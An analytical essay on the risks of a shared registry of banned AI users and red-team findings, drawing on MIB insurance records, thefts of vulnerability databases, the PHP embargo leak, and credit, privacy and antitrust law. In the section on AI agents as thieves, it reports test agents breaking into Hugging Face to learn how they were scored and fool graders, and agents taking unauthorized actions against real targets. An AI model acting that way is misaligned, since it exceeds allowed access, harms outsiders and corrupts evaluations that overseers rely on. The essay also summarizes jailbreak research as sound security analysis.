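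The assumption that breaches are independent is probably the least realistic, as the MOVEit theft showed. Suppose instead that all six companies and the hub use the same file-transfer program, and that thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of exploiting a flaw in it at all seven at once. If the total annual risk stays at 3 percent for each company and 1 percent for the hub, the shared flaw accounts for all of the hub's risk and about a third of each company's.

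| Arrangement with a shared flaw | Yearly risk to one record | Expected yearly loss | Chance that all 60,000 leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records | 3% | 1,800 records | 1% |
| Search-only hub | 3% | 1,800 records | 1% |
| Hub and a full copy at every company | About 12.4% | About 7,450 records | About 12.4% |

Separate storage has lost its main advantage, because there is now a 1 percent chance that a single attack exposes every record, though the expected loss is unchanged. The hub adds no risk in this example, because whenever thieves break into it, they also get the same records from the companies. Full copies are still by far the worst choice, since two-thirds of each company's risk is unrelated to the shared program.

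This is the most favorable case for a hub. If the hub used different software, thieves could break into it in a year when the companies were safe. The hub would again raise each record's risk to about 4 percent, and the chance of losing everything would be about 2 percent, half from the hub and half from the companies' shared program. Different software would still be worthwhile if it made a break-in at the hub less likely.

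The calculation treats every leaked record as equally harmful, which tends to overstate the danger of a hub that stores very little. A breach of the Bureau would expose a code for high blood pressure, while a breach of the insurer might expose the whole medical examination. An AI hub could hold just a scrambled phone number and the word "extortion", and leave the conversations with the company that banned the user. But a pool can reveal something that no single company's records do, such as that four companies have banned the same person.

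## Theft of stored red-team findings and security flaws

A stolen red-team finding mostly endangers people and businesses outside the registry, unlike a stolen record about a person. One example is a business whose stolen files someone later sorts with a chatbot. The registry can't send these victims a breach notice because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Other developers whose models share the weakness are also at risk, even if they never joined the registry.

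A finding loses most of its value once companies fix the weakness, so the damage from a theft depends more on how many of the stored findings still work than on the size of the archive.

Suppose members add 20 findings a week and take six weeks on average to fix each one. About 120 findings (20 × 6) are then open at any time, however old the registry is. If one finding in ten can't be fixed, the 18 fixable findings a week leave about 108 open at any time, while the unfixable ones accumulate at two a week. The registry then holds about 316 working attacks after two years and about 628 after five.

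These figures are invented, but they show that the share of findings companies can't fix matters more in the long run than how fast they fix the rest. An unfixable finding stays useful to a thief until companies retire the affected models, and longer if newer models have the same weakness.

### How long model weaknesses last

A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty code. A language model's behavior comes from its training, so there may be no faulty code to correct. Its developer can train it further or filter its inputs and outputs. Both make an attack harder, but the model may keep the ability the attacker wants to use.

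*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks, adapting the attacks to each defense. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although the developers had mostly reported that attacks almost never succeeded. A registry note that a weakness is "fixed" may therefore mean only that the recorded version of the attack no longer works.

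Safeguards on the leading models have improved, however. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still found universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system tested. But AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in one released six months later.

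Attacks also often work on more than one model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, and the successful attacks often transferred to other models and tasks. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant.

All three studies date from 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. None of the studies followed individual jailbreaks from discovery to fix, so they don't show how long a typical one lasts. But they suggest that a registry would hold a fair number of findings that its members could not fully fix, and that some of these would work on several companies' models.

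### Thefts from stores of unfixed flaws

The closest precedents for such a theft come from software companies and a government database on chemical plants.

| Store | Date of intrusion | What it exposed | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's internal flaw database | Discovered in early 2013 | Descriptions of critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other products | Disputed |
| Mozilla's bug tracker | September 2014 or earlier, until 2015 | 185 restricted entries, 53 of them on severe flaws | One flaw, in an attack on Firefox users |
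| CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool | January 2024 | Possibly the security weaknesses of chemical plants | None known, and the theft itself is unproved |
| F5's development systems | Discovered in August 2025 | Source code and information on undisclosed flaws | None known when F5 announced the breach |

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, gave the fullest account of such a theft. Most of its bug tracker is public, but only trusted users can see entries on flaws that attackers could exploit. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), one of those users had reused a password from another website, and a thief got it when that site leaked it. The earliest confirmed access was in September 2014, though the thief may have got in a year earlier.

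Of the 53 severe flaws the thief read about, Mozilla had already fixed 43 in the released version of Firefox, so those were probably useless to the thief. The other ten remained open after the thief saw them: two for less than a week, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days.

Someone used one unpatched flaw to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site, and Mozilla believes the information about the flaw came from its bug tracker. Mozilla fixed the flaw within 36 days, which was fairly quick, but the attacker had already used it.

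The Microsoft case is less clear because the company did not announce it. Five former employees described the breach to Reuters more than four years later (Menn, 2017, *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013*). They said that little more than a password protected the database, and that Microsoft probably fixed the flaws listed in it within months. A former US defense official said that criminals with such information would have a "skeleton key" to hundreds of millions of computers.

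Microsoft later compared the timing of attacks on other organizations with the dates when each flaw entered the database and when the company released a patch. The former employees said attackers had used flaws listed in the database, but Microsoft concluded that the attackers could have learned of those flaws elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to settle the question. It relied on automatic crash reports, and sophisticated attacks mostly don't cause crashes. A Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company had found no evidence that anyone had stolen information and used it in later attacks.

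Fixing a flaw doesn't protect people who haven't installed the fix. Menn compares the Microsoft breach with the theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Attackers used those tools in the WannaCry attacks of May 2017, which hit British hospitals and other targets. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the attacks exploited about two months earlier, but many computers still lacked it.

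AI companies have an advantage here when they run a model on their own computers, because they can update it for every user at once. They can't update the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded, so an attack that works on one version may keep working for as long as anyone uses that version.

The chemical-plant database is the only one of the four that pooled information from many companies. Between June 2007 and July 2023, plants used it to report their dangerous chemicals, vulnerabilities and security plans to the US government. They also submitted the names of people who needed access to sensitive areas, so officials could check those people for terrorist links. In January 2024 an intruder got into a device connected to the system. CISA (2024) told the companies that it had found no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond that device.

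However, an official notice to Congress, included in a letter from US Senator Grassley (2025), said that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence" because it had limited visibility into the aging system. Copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment as the encrypted data, though CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them. Mozilla's logs, by contrast, showed exactly which entries the thief had opened and when, so its engineers knew which flaws to fix first.

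The chemical-plant case also shows how differently people treat personal data and security flaws. The notice to Congress rated the risk of harm to the 506,191 people whose details were in the system, but played down the information about the plants, much of which might already be public. A plant can't quickly move a storage tank, though, so anyone who stole an unpublished assessment could endanger the plant's neighbors for years. A finding that a model can give dangerous help with biology is similar in that respect.

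A government-backed hacking group stole information about unpatched flaws from F5, whose equipment manages and protects network traffic for large organizations. The company learned of the intrusion on August 9, 2025, according to Security Affairs' *A sophisticated nation-state actor breached F5 systems*, and announced it on October 15. CERT-EU's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in F5 Products* (2025), an advisory from the European Union's cybersecurity service, says the group had long-term access to F5's source code and to information about flaws that F5 had neither disclosed nor patched. F5 released patches on the day of the announcement.

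The group may therefore have had exploitable flaws for more than two months after F5 discovered the breach, while customers did not know they were at risk. F5's October update covered 44 flaws, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, though the group may not have read about all of them. CISA called the group an "imminent threat" to federal networks in an emergency directive, which FedRAMP (2025), the US government's approval program for cloud services, passed on to its suppliers. According to the directive, the stolen code could also help the group find new flaws.

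CERT-EU knew of no attacks using the flaws when F5 announced the breach. That isn't very reassuring, since government spies try to avoid notice and outsiders had only just learned what to look for.

There is public evidence of harm from only one of these four cases, the Mozilla theft. The others may also have caused harm, because an investigator who finds an attack can often identify the flaw it used but usually can't tell whether the attacker stole the information, bought it or discovered the flaw independently.

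### Leaks by people with permission to know

A shared finding can also leak without a break-in. Since 2008, a Microsoft program has told security companies about flaws shortly before the company releases the patches, so their products can block attacks from the start. Like an AI registry, the program gives competing firms dangerous information early because they can use it to protect people.

In March 2012, code for exploiting a serious Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had reported the flaw, recognized material from his report in the code. Microsoft traced the leak to its program, and in May it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft could identify the source partly because the leaked material was distinctive.

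The suspicions in 2025 were harder to resolve. On July 7, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, one day before the company released patches. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws and reports them to the makers, said Microsoft had notified members of the program on June 24, July 3 and July 7. He thought a leak from the program was the most likely explanation.

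The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so other people knew where to look for the flaws. Microsoft attributed early attacks to groups in China and investigated whether they had learned of the flaws through the program. In August, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese companies sample attack code before a patch was out.

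The PHP leak of October 2026 involved many more parties. PHP is a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), the security firm Calif discovered two critical PHP flaws in August through an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI, the security firm Wiz and others verified the flaws. Those involved tried to keep them secret until patches were ready, partly because current AI models can quickly turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack.

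In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026), Alexandre Daubois, a member of the team, dates the formal report to August 27 and the release of the patches to October 21. The PHP flaws therefore had to stay secret for almost eight weeks. Daubois also explains that the fix for one of them changed 390 files. The companies hosting the most websites received fixes before the public did.

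A confidentiality agreement can't bind someone who hears a secret secondhand. On October 20, two days before PHP planned to release the patches, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on Hacker News. The post was removed, but screenshots had already spread. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws, while acknowledging that "we were all supposed to wait". PHP released the patches a day early. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user later admitted to breaking the embargo but claimed not to have known of any restrictions.

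The leak caused harm even though the patches were almost ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that some website owners shut their sites down as a precaution. Daubois says the rumors were right that the flaws were severe but wrong about most of the details people needed to protect themselves. The most repeated advice, to turn off a particular setting, helped against only one of the two flaws.

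The public leak can't explain the earliest attacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon detected an attempt four days before the patches came out. That was three days before the forum post. Whittaker (2026) suggests in *PHP had a rough week for security* that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

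Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that widespread attack activity began shortly after the release. But Whittaker wrote on October 30 that the mass hacks many people had expected had not come. Both reports can be true, since the flaws were difficult to exploit and many attempts presumably failed. Whittaker concluded that the secrecy had largely worked, because the biggest hosts were protected before most attackers knew what to look for.

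That is good evidence that a large group can keep a dangerous finding secret for several weeks. Members of an AI registry would have to keep many such secrets at once, some of them indefinitely. When the PHP secret came out, the maintainers released the patches a day early. A company that has no fix for a weakness in its model can only restrict the model, watch for the attack or withdraw the model.

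### AI agents as possible thieves

AI models under test may also try to steal stored findings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI initially said the agents wanted to steal the solutions, The Decoder reported. The evaluation organization METR later investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive seems instead to have been to learn how the test was scored.

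OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of what agents had done and reasoned. They relied heavily on AI tools to analyze the records and described those tools as often unreliable, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general picture.

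There was another such incident that month. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AISI, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. It did not think anyone had been harmed, but it did not know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

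Anyone who stores tests for AI models, including the rules for scoring them, should guard against theft by the models themselves. A model that had seen a stolen test could pass it without being safe, so developers would have to replace the test even if no human attacker ever saw it.

### Whether attackers would find the weaknesses anyway

Supporters of sharing can reply that a thief often gains little, because attackers discover many of the same weaknesses on their own. Secrecy then mainly hurts other developers, who could have fixed their models if someone had warned them. Microsoft's study of its 2013 breach relied on a similar argument. In another example, Whittaker reports that several PHP bugs found in 2024 stayed unfixed because the researchers who found them did not think anyone could exploit them. Two years later, a different team used AI to develop working attacks.

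*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 attack tools from a private stockpile to measure how often people rediscover flaws in ordinary software. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and that a flaw and its attack tool last almost seven years on average.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a much higher figure. It studied more than 4,300 flaws, including ones in Firefox, Chrome and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year. About 14 percent of the Android flaws had a second discoverer within 60 days.

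The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of flaws. A stockpile tends to contain flaws that skilled people consider worth keeping secret, while reports to software makers include many that are easier to find. Both studies also count only recorded rediscoveries, so they miss attackers who find a flaw and use it secretly. Even if the true rate were twice the higher estimate, it would take more than a year before anyone else found most of the flaws, so a thief who stole them would usually be getting something new.

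But these figures predate AI models that can search software for flaws. Researchers now run similar models on the same code, so they should find the same flaws more often. Whittaker expects AI to expose many more bugs that have gone unnoticed for years in old software like PHP. If so, the reply is stronger for software today than it was in 2017.

It may be stronger still for jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can try to find one. A stolen jailbreak would have saved a skilled attacker hardly any work on the model that AISI's experts got past in ten minutes, but most of a working day on the model that took them seven hours. An amateur might never have found a jailbreak for the second model, so a leak would help unskilled attackers most. As safeguards improve, jailbreaks become harder to rediscover, and collections of working ones, such as the "jailbreak repositories" that the Frontier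 Model Forum's members exchange, become more valuable to steal.

The case for sharing also depends on whether the recipients can act on the warning. Suppose outsiders have a 14 percent chance of finding a weakness within 60 days, as with the Android flaws, and that this chance grows evenly over time. Suppose also that companies working separately need all 60 days to fix it. If a warning from a competitor lets them finish in 20 days, the chance that outsiders find the weakness first falls to about 5 percent. Even if sharing adds a 3 percent chance of a leak before the fix, the total risk is about 8 percent, still below 14 percent.

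If nobody can fix the weakness, sharing saves no time. The outsiders' chance stays at 14 percent over the same 60 days, and the possible leak raises the total to about 17 percent. Sharing could still be worthwhile if it helped other companies detect the attack or persuaded them to delay releasing a model. But they can often do both knowing only the type of weakness and its severity, without a working copy of the attack.

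## Errors, appeals and the law on shared lists of people

A wrong record about a person can do harm even when the registry is working as planned, if members believe it, whereas a red-team finding does harm mainly after someone steals it. During the Bureau's first seventy years, people in its file had almost no way to dispute such errors. They gained rights in steps between 1974 and 2003, partly because of pressure from regulators, and many of those rights now rest on laws that may not cover a list of banned AI users.

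### How people in the file gained rights

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let Americans find out what consumer reporting agencies held on them, except medical information. The Bureau's 1974 rules did let applicants learn what was in their files and have mistakes corrected, and also required notice and a signed authorization. According to Westin, the Bureau passed each request to the insurer that had filed the report, and the insurer sent medical details to the applicant's doctor, so an applicant who wanted to check a psychiatric code had to involve a physician.

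At a 1979 panel of insurance specialists, published in *Individual Risk Classification* (Woodman, End and colleagues, 1979), Alan Ferguson of Prudential recalled that the Bureau once "wasn't even listed in the phone book". By the time of the panel, it was listed and anyone could ask to see their record.

The federal Privacy Protection Study Commission had meanwhile examined the whole industry. Its 1977 report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*, found that records now affected people "more easily, more broadly, and often more unfairly" than in the past. Its 17 recommendations on insurance included limiting how long authorizations lasted and telling people why an insurer had refused them or charged them more.

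Aetna, whose president had served on the Commission, adopted most of the recommendations voluntarily. Its speaker on the 1979 panel said this cost almost $270,000 in 1978 for individual life and health insurance, plus about 60 cents for each policy issued after that. Complaints and inquiries about refusals fell substantially once the company explained its reasons by letter. Out of 350 letters about health insurance, about 12 people a month asked for more medical detail, fewer than Aetna had expected.

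The panel also heard the results of a national opinion survey. Some 53 percent of the public thought insurers were justified in keeping a file of suspected frauds, but 65 percent wanted the law to decide what kinds of personal information insurers could gather. Among insurance executives, 79 percent disagreed with leaving that decision to the law.

Virginia passed the first state law based on the Commission's work, and it took effect in July 1978. In 1980, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model law for other states to copy (NAIC, 2021). Seventeen states enacted it, according to Password Protected's *Navigating Cybersecurity and Data Privacy Regulations in the Insurance Industry* (2024). David Linowes, who had chaired the Commission, said in 1989 that industry's response had been "a little too slow to be meaningful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.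 Industry Does a Poor Job of Protecting Privacy, Study Says*.

The model law, reprinted with proposed edits in NAIC's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act* (2020), fits the Bureau closely, with a category for organizations that collect personal information from insurers to detect fraud or concealment. If such an organization holds information in code, it must give the person an accurate translation in plain language. Westin's study illustrates the need for this with the US military, which for years put code numbers with derogatory medical meanings on discharge papers. Most veterans probably didn't know what the numbers meant when they showed the papers to employers.

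Under the model law, an insurer has thirty business days to correct a disputed record or explain its refusal. An insurer that corrects the record must send the correction to the organization that supplied the information, to any pool that has systematically received such records from the insurer in the past seven years, and to recent recipients whom the person names. If the insurer refuses, the person can file a short statement of disagreement, which must accompany the record from then on.

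The model law also turned the Bureau's rule against relying on a code alone into a stricter legal duty. MIB forbids members to use a code as the "sole basis" for a decision. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 12* bars an insurer from basing a refusal or a higher price "in whole or in part" on information from a pool that insurers supply, but lets it use further information that the pooled record leads it to. An underwriter who refused an applicant partly because of a code and partly because of a borderline blood test might satisfy MIB's rule as worded, but would break the Massachusetts law.

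The same section bars insurers from refusing someone because another insurer did. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11*, they may not ask about an earlier refusal unless they also ask for the reasons. A refusal without reasons is poor evidence, as car insurance shows. Westin cites a 1974 federal study of the four million drivers in "assigned risk" pools, which guaranteed cover, at almost twice the price, to people whom ordinary insurers had turned away. About 3.3 million of these drivers had not had an accident in three years. A federal official suggested that a company might reject such drivers because it wanted no more business from their area or their agent. A ban by an AI company can be just as hard to interpret, because companies prohibit different things.

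### The "alert only" exception

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that refuses someone or charges them more because of a consumer report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. According to the FTC's announcement of the change, the Bureau's rules excused members from this duty until 1995 if they had used its information only as an alert that an applicant might need further investigation.

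The exception covered nearly every case. The Bureau forbade members to decide on a code alone, so an insurer that followed the rules could use a code only as an alert and never owed anyone a notice. An insurer owed a notice only if it had broken the Bureau's rule, and it then had good reason not to disclose the violation.

An examination might confirm the high blood pressure that the woman in the earlier example left out of her second application, and the second insurer might then charge her more. Before October 1995, the insurer could treat the examination as the whole explanation for the higher charge. She might never learn that a code had prompted the examination, or that the Bureau's file contained other codes about her, some of them possibly wrong.

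FTC staff closed the gap with an opinion letter, which the Bureau accepted. From October 2, 1995, a member had to notify the applicant when three things had happened:

1. The member received information about the applicant from the Bureau.
2. That information alerted the member to a possible need for further investigation.
3. The member refused the application or charged more, wholly or partly because of what the investigation found.

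An applicant who received the notice could get a free copy of the file by asking within 30 days, a limit that is now 60 days. FindLaw's *Consumer Reports* explains that the insurer must send the notice even if the report played only a small part in the decision. But under the third condition, an applicant who gives up during a long investigation gets no notice, because the insurer never refused her.

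The operators of an AI registry would be tempted to copy the old exception. Lantern, the platforms' child-safety exchange, already describes its signals as reasons to investigate. Suppose Company B finds a new customer in the registry, watches the account more closely as a result, and closes it over a minor breach of its terms that it would have missed in anyone else's account. Company B could truthfully say it acted on its own evidence. The customer would not know the registry existed, and the same thing could happen at the next company.

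Notifying people has a real drawback, since it could warn an extortionist to change phone numbers. The model insurance law deals with a similar problem by letting insurers withhold some details if they reasonably suspect crime or fraud. They must still give the reason for the decision, and their suspicion must rest on specific information that the state's insurance commissioner can review. No official has that role for AI companies.

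Since a 2003 amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people have been able to get a free copy of their Bureau file every year without first being refused insurance. By 2016 they could request it online, and the Bureau charged $10.50 for extra copies.

### How often the Bureau's file is wrong

MIB said in 2016 that 1 to 2 percent of the files it disclosed to people needed amending because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Its critic AnnualMedicalReport.com said 3 percent of people who received their files in 1996 found inaccuracies. The website also estimated that 5 to 10 percent of medical report files contain errors, but MIB's quotation from the website gives no source for the estimate.

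The two main figures may not conflict, because one counts people who found errors and the other counts files that MIB amended after a dispute. If half of the 3 percent who found errors persuaded the reporting insurer that the file was wrong, 1.5 percent of disclosed files would have needed amending.

Both figures count only people who asked for their files, so neither is an error rate for the whole database. These people may be unusually likely to have a problem, for instance after an insurer has refused them, which would make the figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because the insurer that reported an item also investigates disputes about it and may defend a mistake, and because people may not notice that a broad medical category describes them badly. AnnualMedicalReport.com cited a 1999 poll in which 84 percent of Americans had either not heard of MIB or not known that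 they dealt with it. MIB replied that every applicant gets a notice about it, but applicants may not read or remember the notice.

Even a 1 to 2 percent error rate in the Bureau's 15 million American files in 1993 would have affected 150,000 to 300,000 people.

In the best-known complaint about the file, the code was misleading rather than plainly false. Josh Kratka, an attorney with the Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group, described a man who told an insurer that he had been an alcoholic, had stayed sober for several years and regularly attended Alcoholics Anonymous. The insurer turned him down and sent the Bureau a code meaning "alcohol abuse; dangerous to health". The next insurer learned of the "alcohol abuse" from the Bureau and charged him 25 percent more.

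MIB answered that the second insurer would have had to investigate before charging more, and repeated its argument that honest applicants have nothing to fear. The first point describes what the rules require the insurer to do, which it may not have done. MIB's reply also called the applicant "Mr. Kratka", the name of the attorney who told the story. The mistake is awkward in a defense of the database's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the database is inaccurate.

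The case is limited evidence because the account is undated and comes through a campaigning website. An insurer that knew the man's full history might also have charged him 25 percent more, since recovering alcoholics can relapse. But the case still shows a kind of error that would probably not appear in the figures on amended files. If he had disputed the code, the first insurer could have replied that he had abused alcohol. The code left out his recovery, which he had disclosed and which mattered most to his present risk.

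A record of an AI ban could lose its context in the same way. A security researcher who asks a model to draft a ransom letter for a staff training exercise might appear in the registry under "extortion". Company A could confirm that the request took place, and the entry would stay.

### When members copy a mistake

Suppose six AI companies together ban 100,000 people in a year, each person is banned by one company, and 2 percent of the bans are mistakes. The 2 percent is invented. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts and successful appeals, but these have the same weakness as MIB's figure, because many wrongly banned people never appeal.

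If the companies keep their bans to themselves, 2,000 people are each wrongly refused by one company and can still go to the other five. If all six automatically refuse anyone on a shared list, and the same 2,000 people try all six, there are 12,000 wrongful refusals and none of those people can use any of the leading developers.

The Bureau bars its members from making a decision based on a code alone. The same rule in a shared AI registry would require each of the other five companies to investigate before deciding. How much this helps depends on how independent their investigations are.

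| What the other five companies do | Wrongful refusals | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Never see the list | 2,000 | 2,000 original mistakes |
| Refuse everyone on it | 12,000 | 2,000 × 6 |
| Investigate, and clear 80% of the mistakes | 4,000 | 2,000 + 20% of 10,000 |
| Investigate, but mostly defer, and clear 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 + 80% of 10,000 |

Five reviewers who all read Company A's summary will tend to repeat Company A's mistake. They would be less likely to repeat it if they read the original conversations or the customer's own explanation. Without an equivalent of the insurer's medical examination, the rule would probably protect AI companies' customers less than it protects insurance applicants.

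The rule is also expensive. If all 100,000 people apply to all five other companies, the companies have to carry out 500,000 investigations, which at fifteen minutes each would take about 65 people working full-time for a year (125,000 hours). Six large companies could afford that, but a manager at any of them could save money by telling reviewers to trust the list. The checks would also let in some real abusers. If reviewers wrongly cleared one in ten of the 490,000 cases in which the original ban was right, they would open 49,000 accounts that automatic refusal would have prevented.

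A correction has to reach every company that received the original mistake. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 people appeal to the company that banned them and win. If the other five companies copied the bans and never hear about the appeals, 2,500 wrongful refusals remain in place. The model insurance law's duty to pass on corrections addresses this problem, and a registry could adopt the same duty even where no law requires it.

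### Whether US credit-reporting law would apply

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people in the Bureau's file most of their federal rights. Whether it would do the same for banned AI users depends on how its definitions apply to a new kind of list.

A body that regularly compiles consumer reports for others counts as a consumer reporting agency whether it works for fees, for dues or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis". That wording fits the Bureau and would also fit a nonprofit registry run by an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

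A report counts as a consumer report only if it contains information bearing on a person's credit, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. An entry that accuses someone of extortion bears on character. Even if the registry scrambled the person's phone number, members would still use the entry to recognize the person.

The requirement about purpose is harder to apply. People must use the information, or expect to use it, in deciding whether a consumer is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other purposes. These other purposes include reviewing whether an existing customer still meets the terms of an account, and business transactions that the consumer starts. Signing up for a paid chatbot looks like such a transaction, but it is less certain that signing up for a free account is one.

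A case from the mid-1970s supports a broad reading of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In *Greenway v. Information Dynamics*, federal courts applied the Act to a company that gave stores lists of people whose checks had bounced. A list of people whom AI companies have banned for misuse is similar in form, since it also warns one business about a customer's conduct at another.

The companies could argue that the registry is a security tool and has nothing to do with eligibility. Data brokers already sell fraud-detection services on roughly this basis, under contracts that forbid customers from using the results to decide whether someone qualifies for a product. The argument would be fairly strong if members used a match only to filter dangerous requests more strictly, but weak if they used it to close accounts.

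The Act protects individuals, so an entry about a company that buys access to a model would generally fall outside it. The Act also excludes reports that contain only information about the reporting company's own dealings with the consumer. Company A could therefore probably tell Company B directly about a user it had banned without either becoming a consumer reporting agency. A central body that collected the same facts from six companies and supplied them to all six would have more trouble using that exclusion. The law may thus favor direct messages between companies over a central registry, even though the messages could leave six companies with copies that nobody is responsible for correcting.

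If the Act did apply, the registry would have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy and show people their files. It would also have to investigate disputes, usually within 30 days, and drop most adverse information after seven years. Members would have to notify people they refused. A 1995 FTC staff opinion suggests that they would have to do so even if the registry called a match an alert, but the opinion does not bind courts. People could sue over violations and seek punitive damages for deliberate ones, according to FindLaw.

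Even then, banned users might have fewer rights than insurance applicants. The Act entitles people to a free yearly report from specialist agencies that keep nationwide files on medical records, tenancies, check writing, employment or insurance claims. That list does not include AI bans. Insurers must get consent before they obtain a Bureau report under a rule about medical information, and the state laws based on the NAIC model apply only to insurance.

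No court appears to have decided whether access to an AI model counts as something a person can be "eligible" for under the Act. If it doesn't, people on the list would depend mainly on general privacy laws and the companies' own promises. They could also sue for defamation, but American courts often protect a warning given in good faith to someone with a shared interest in it.

### European data-protection law

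The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly any organized use of personal data, regardless of how eligibility is defined. This includes data that an American company collects about EU residents when it offers them a service. Scrambled identifiers would probably still count as personal data for members that could match them to their own customers.

The companies would first need a legal ground for sharing. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their need for the data against the person's rights. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so a narrow list of confirmed extortionists might pass this test. A list that included people banned for rude or sexual prompts would be much harder to justify.

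A further rule lets companies process data on criminal convictions and offenses only under official control or where EU or national law specifically allows it. An entry marked "extortion" is an accusation of a crime, though countries differ on how far the rule covers suspicions. One possible route is the Dutch licensing system, under which a company generally needs a license from the data protection authority to share data about suspected crimes with other companies. Dutch banks and insurers run a shared warning register with the authority's permission.

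The registry and its members would normally have one month to notify anyone whose data they had received from someone else. They could delay if notifying the person would seriously undermine the purpose of holding the data, as it might during an active investigation. People could demand a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and object to the processing. A company that corrects a record must pass the correction to everyone it sent the record to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

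The GDPR has its own version of the rule against deciding on a code alone. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators have said that token human approval does not exempt a decision from this rule. The Massachusetts insurance rule is stricter in one respect, because it bars even a careful human underwriter from giving the pooled record any weight.

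The automated-decision rule may apply to the registry as well as its members. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on the score. If AI companies refused almost everyone the registry matched, a listed person could argue that the registry had in effect made the decision. But a yes-or-no match differs from a calculated score, and no court seems to have ruled on such a case.

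It is also unsettled whether losing an AI account is significant enough. It probably isn't for someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays, but a freelance programmer could lose work. Pooling strengthens the programmer's argument, because being excluded from every leading model at once is much more serious than being banned by one company with five competitors.

### Competition law

American antitrust law distinguishes between sharing information about customers and agreeing not to do business with them. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed competing cement makers to share information that helped them avoid fraud by buyers, as well as lists of customers who were behind on payments. The government had not shown that the companies had agreed on what to do with the lists.

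An AI registry would be safest on the same terms. If each company investigates a match and makes its own decision, the exchange resembles the cement makers' lists, so the rule against deciding on a match alone would also give the companies some legal protection if they followed it. If the members promise to refuse everyone on the list, a banned customer could call it a group boycott, though that would not automatically make it illegal. Courts are hardest on boycotts in which powerful companies shut out a competitor, and in other cases they usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint refusal to serve extortionists would have obvious benefits and do little harm to competition.

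Joint action against people who copy models is riskier, because some of the targets are competitors. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply stores that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal, and would have been even if the copying itself was unlawful. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared a list of suspected copiers and agreed to cut them off, their agreement would look much like the designers' scheme. They could try to argue that their case is different because copies without safeguards are dangerous.

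A 2015 US cybersecurity law, passed with an expiry date, exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Even while in force, it would be a poor fit for much of what AI companies ban people for. Writing messages for a romance scam, for example, need not threaten any computer system.

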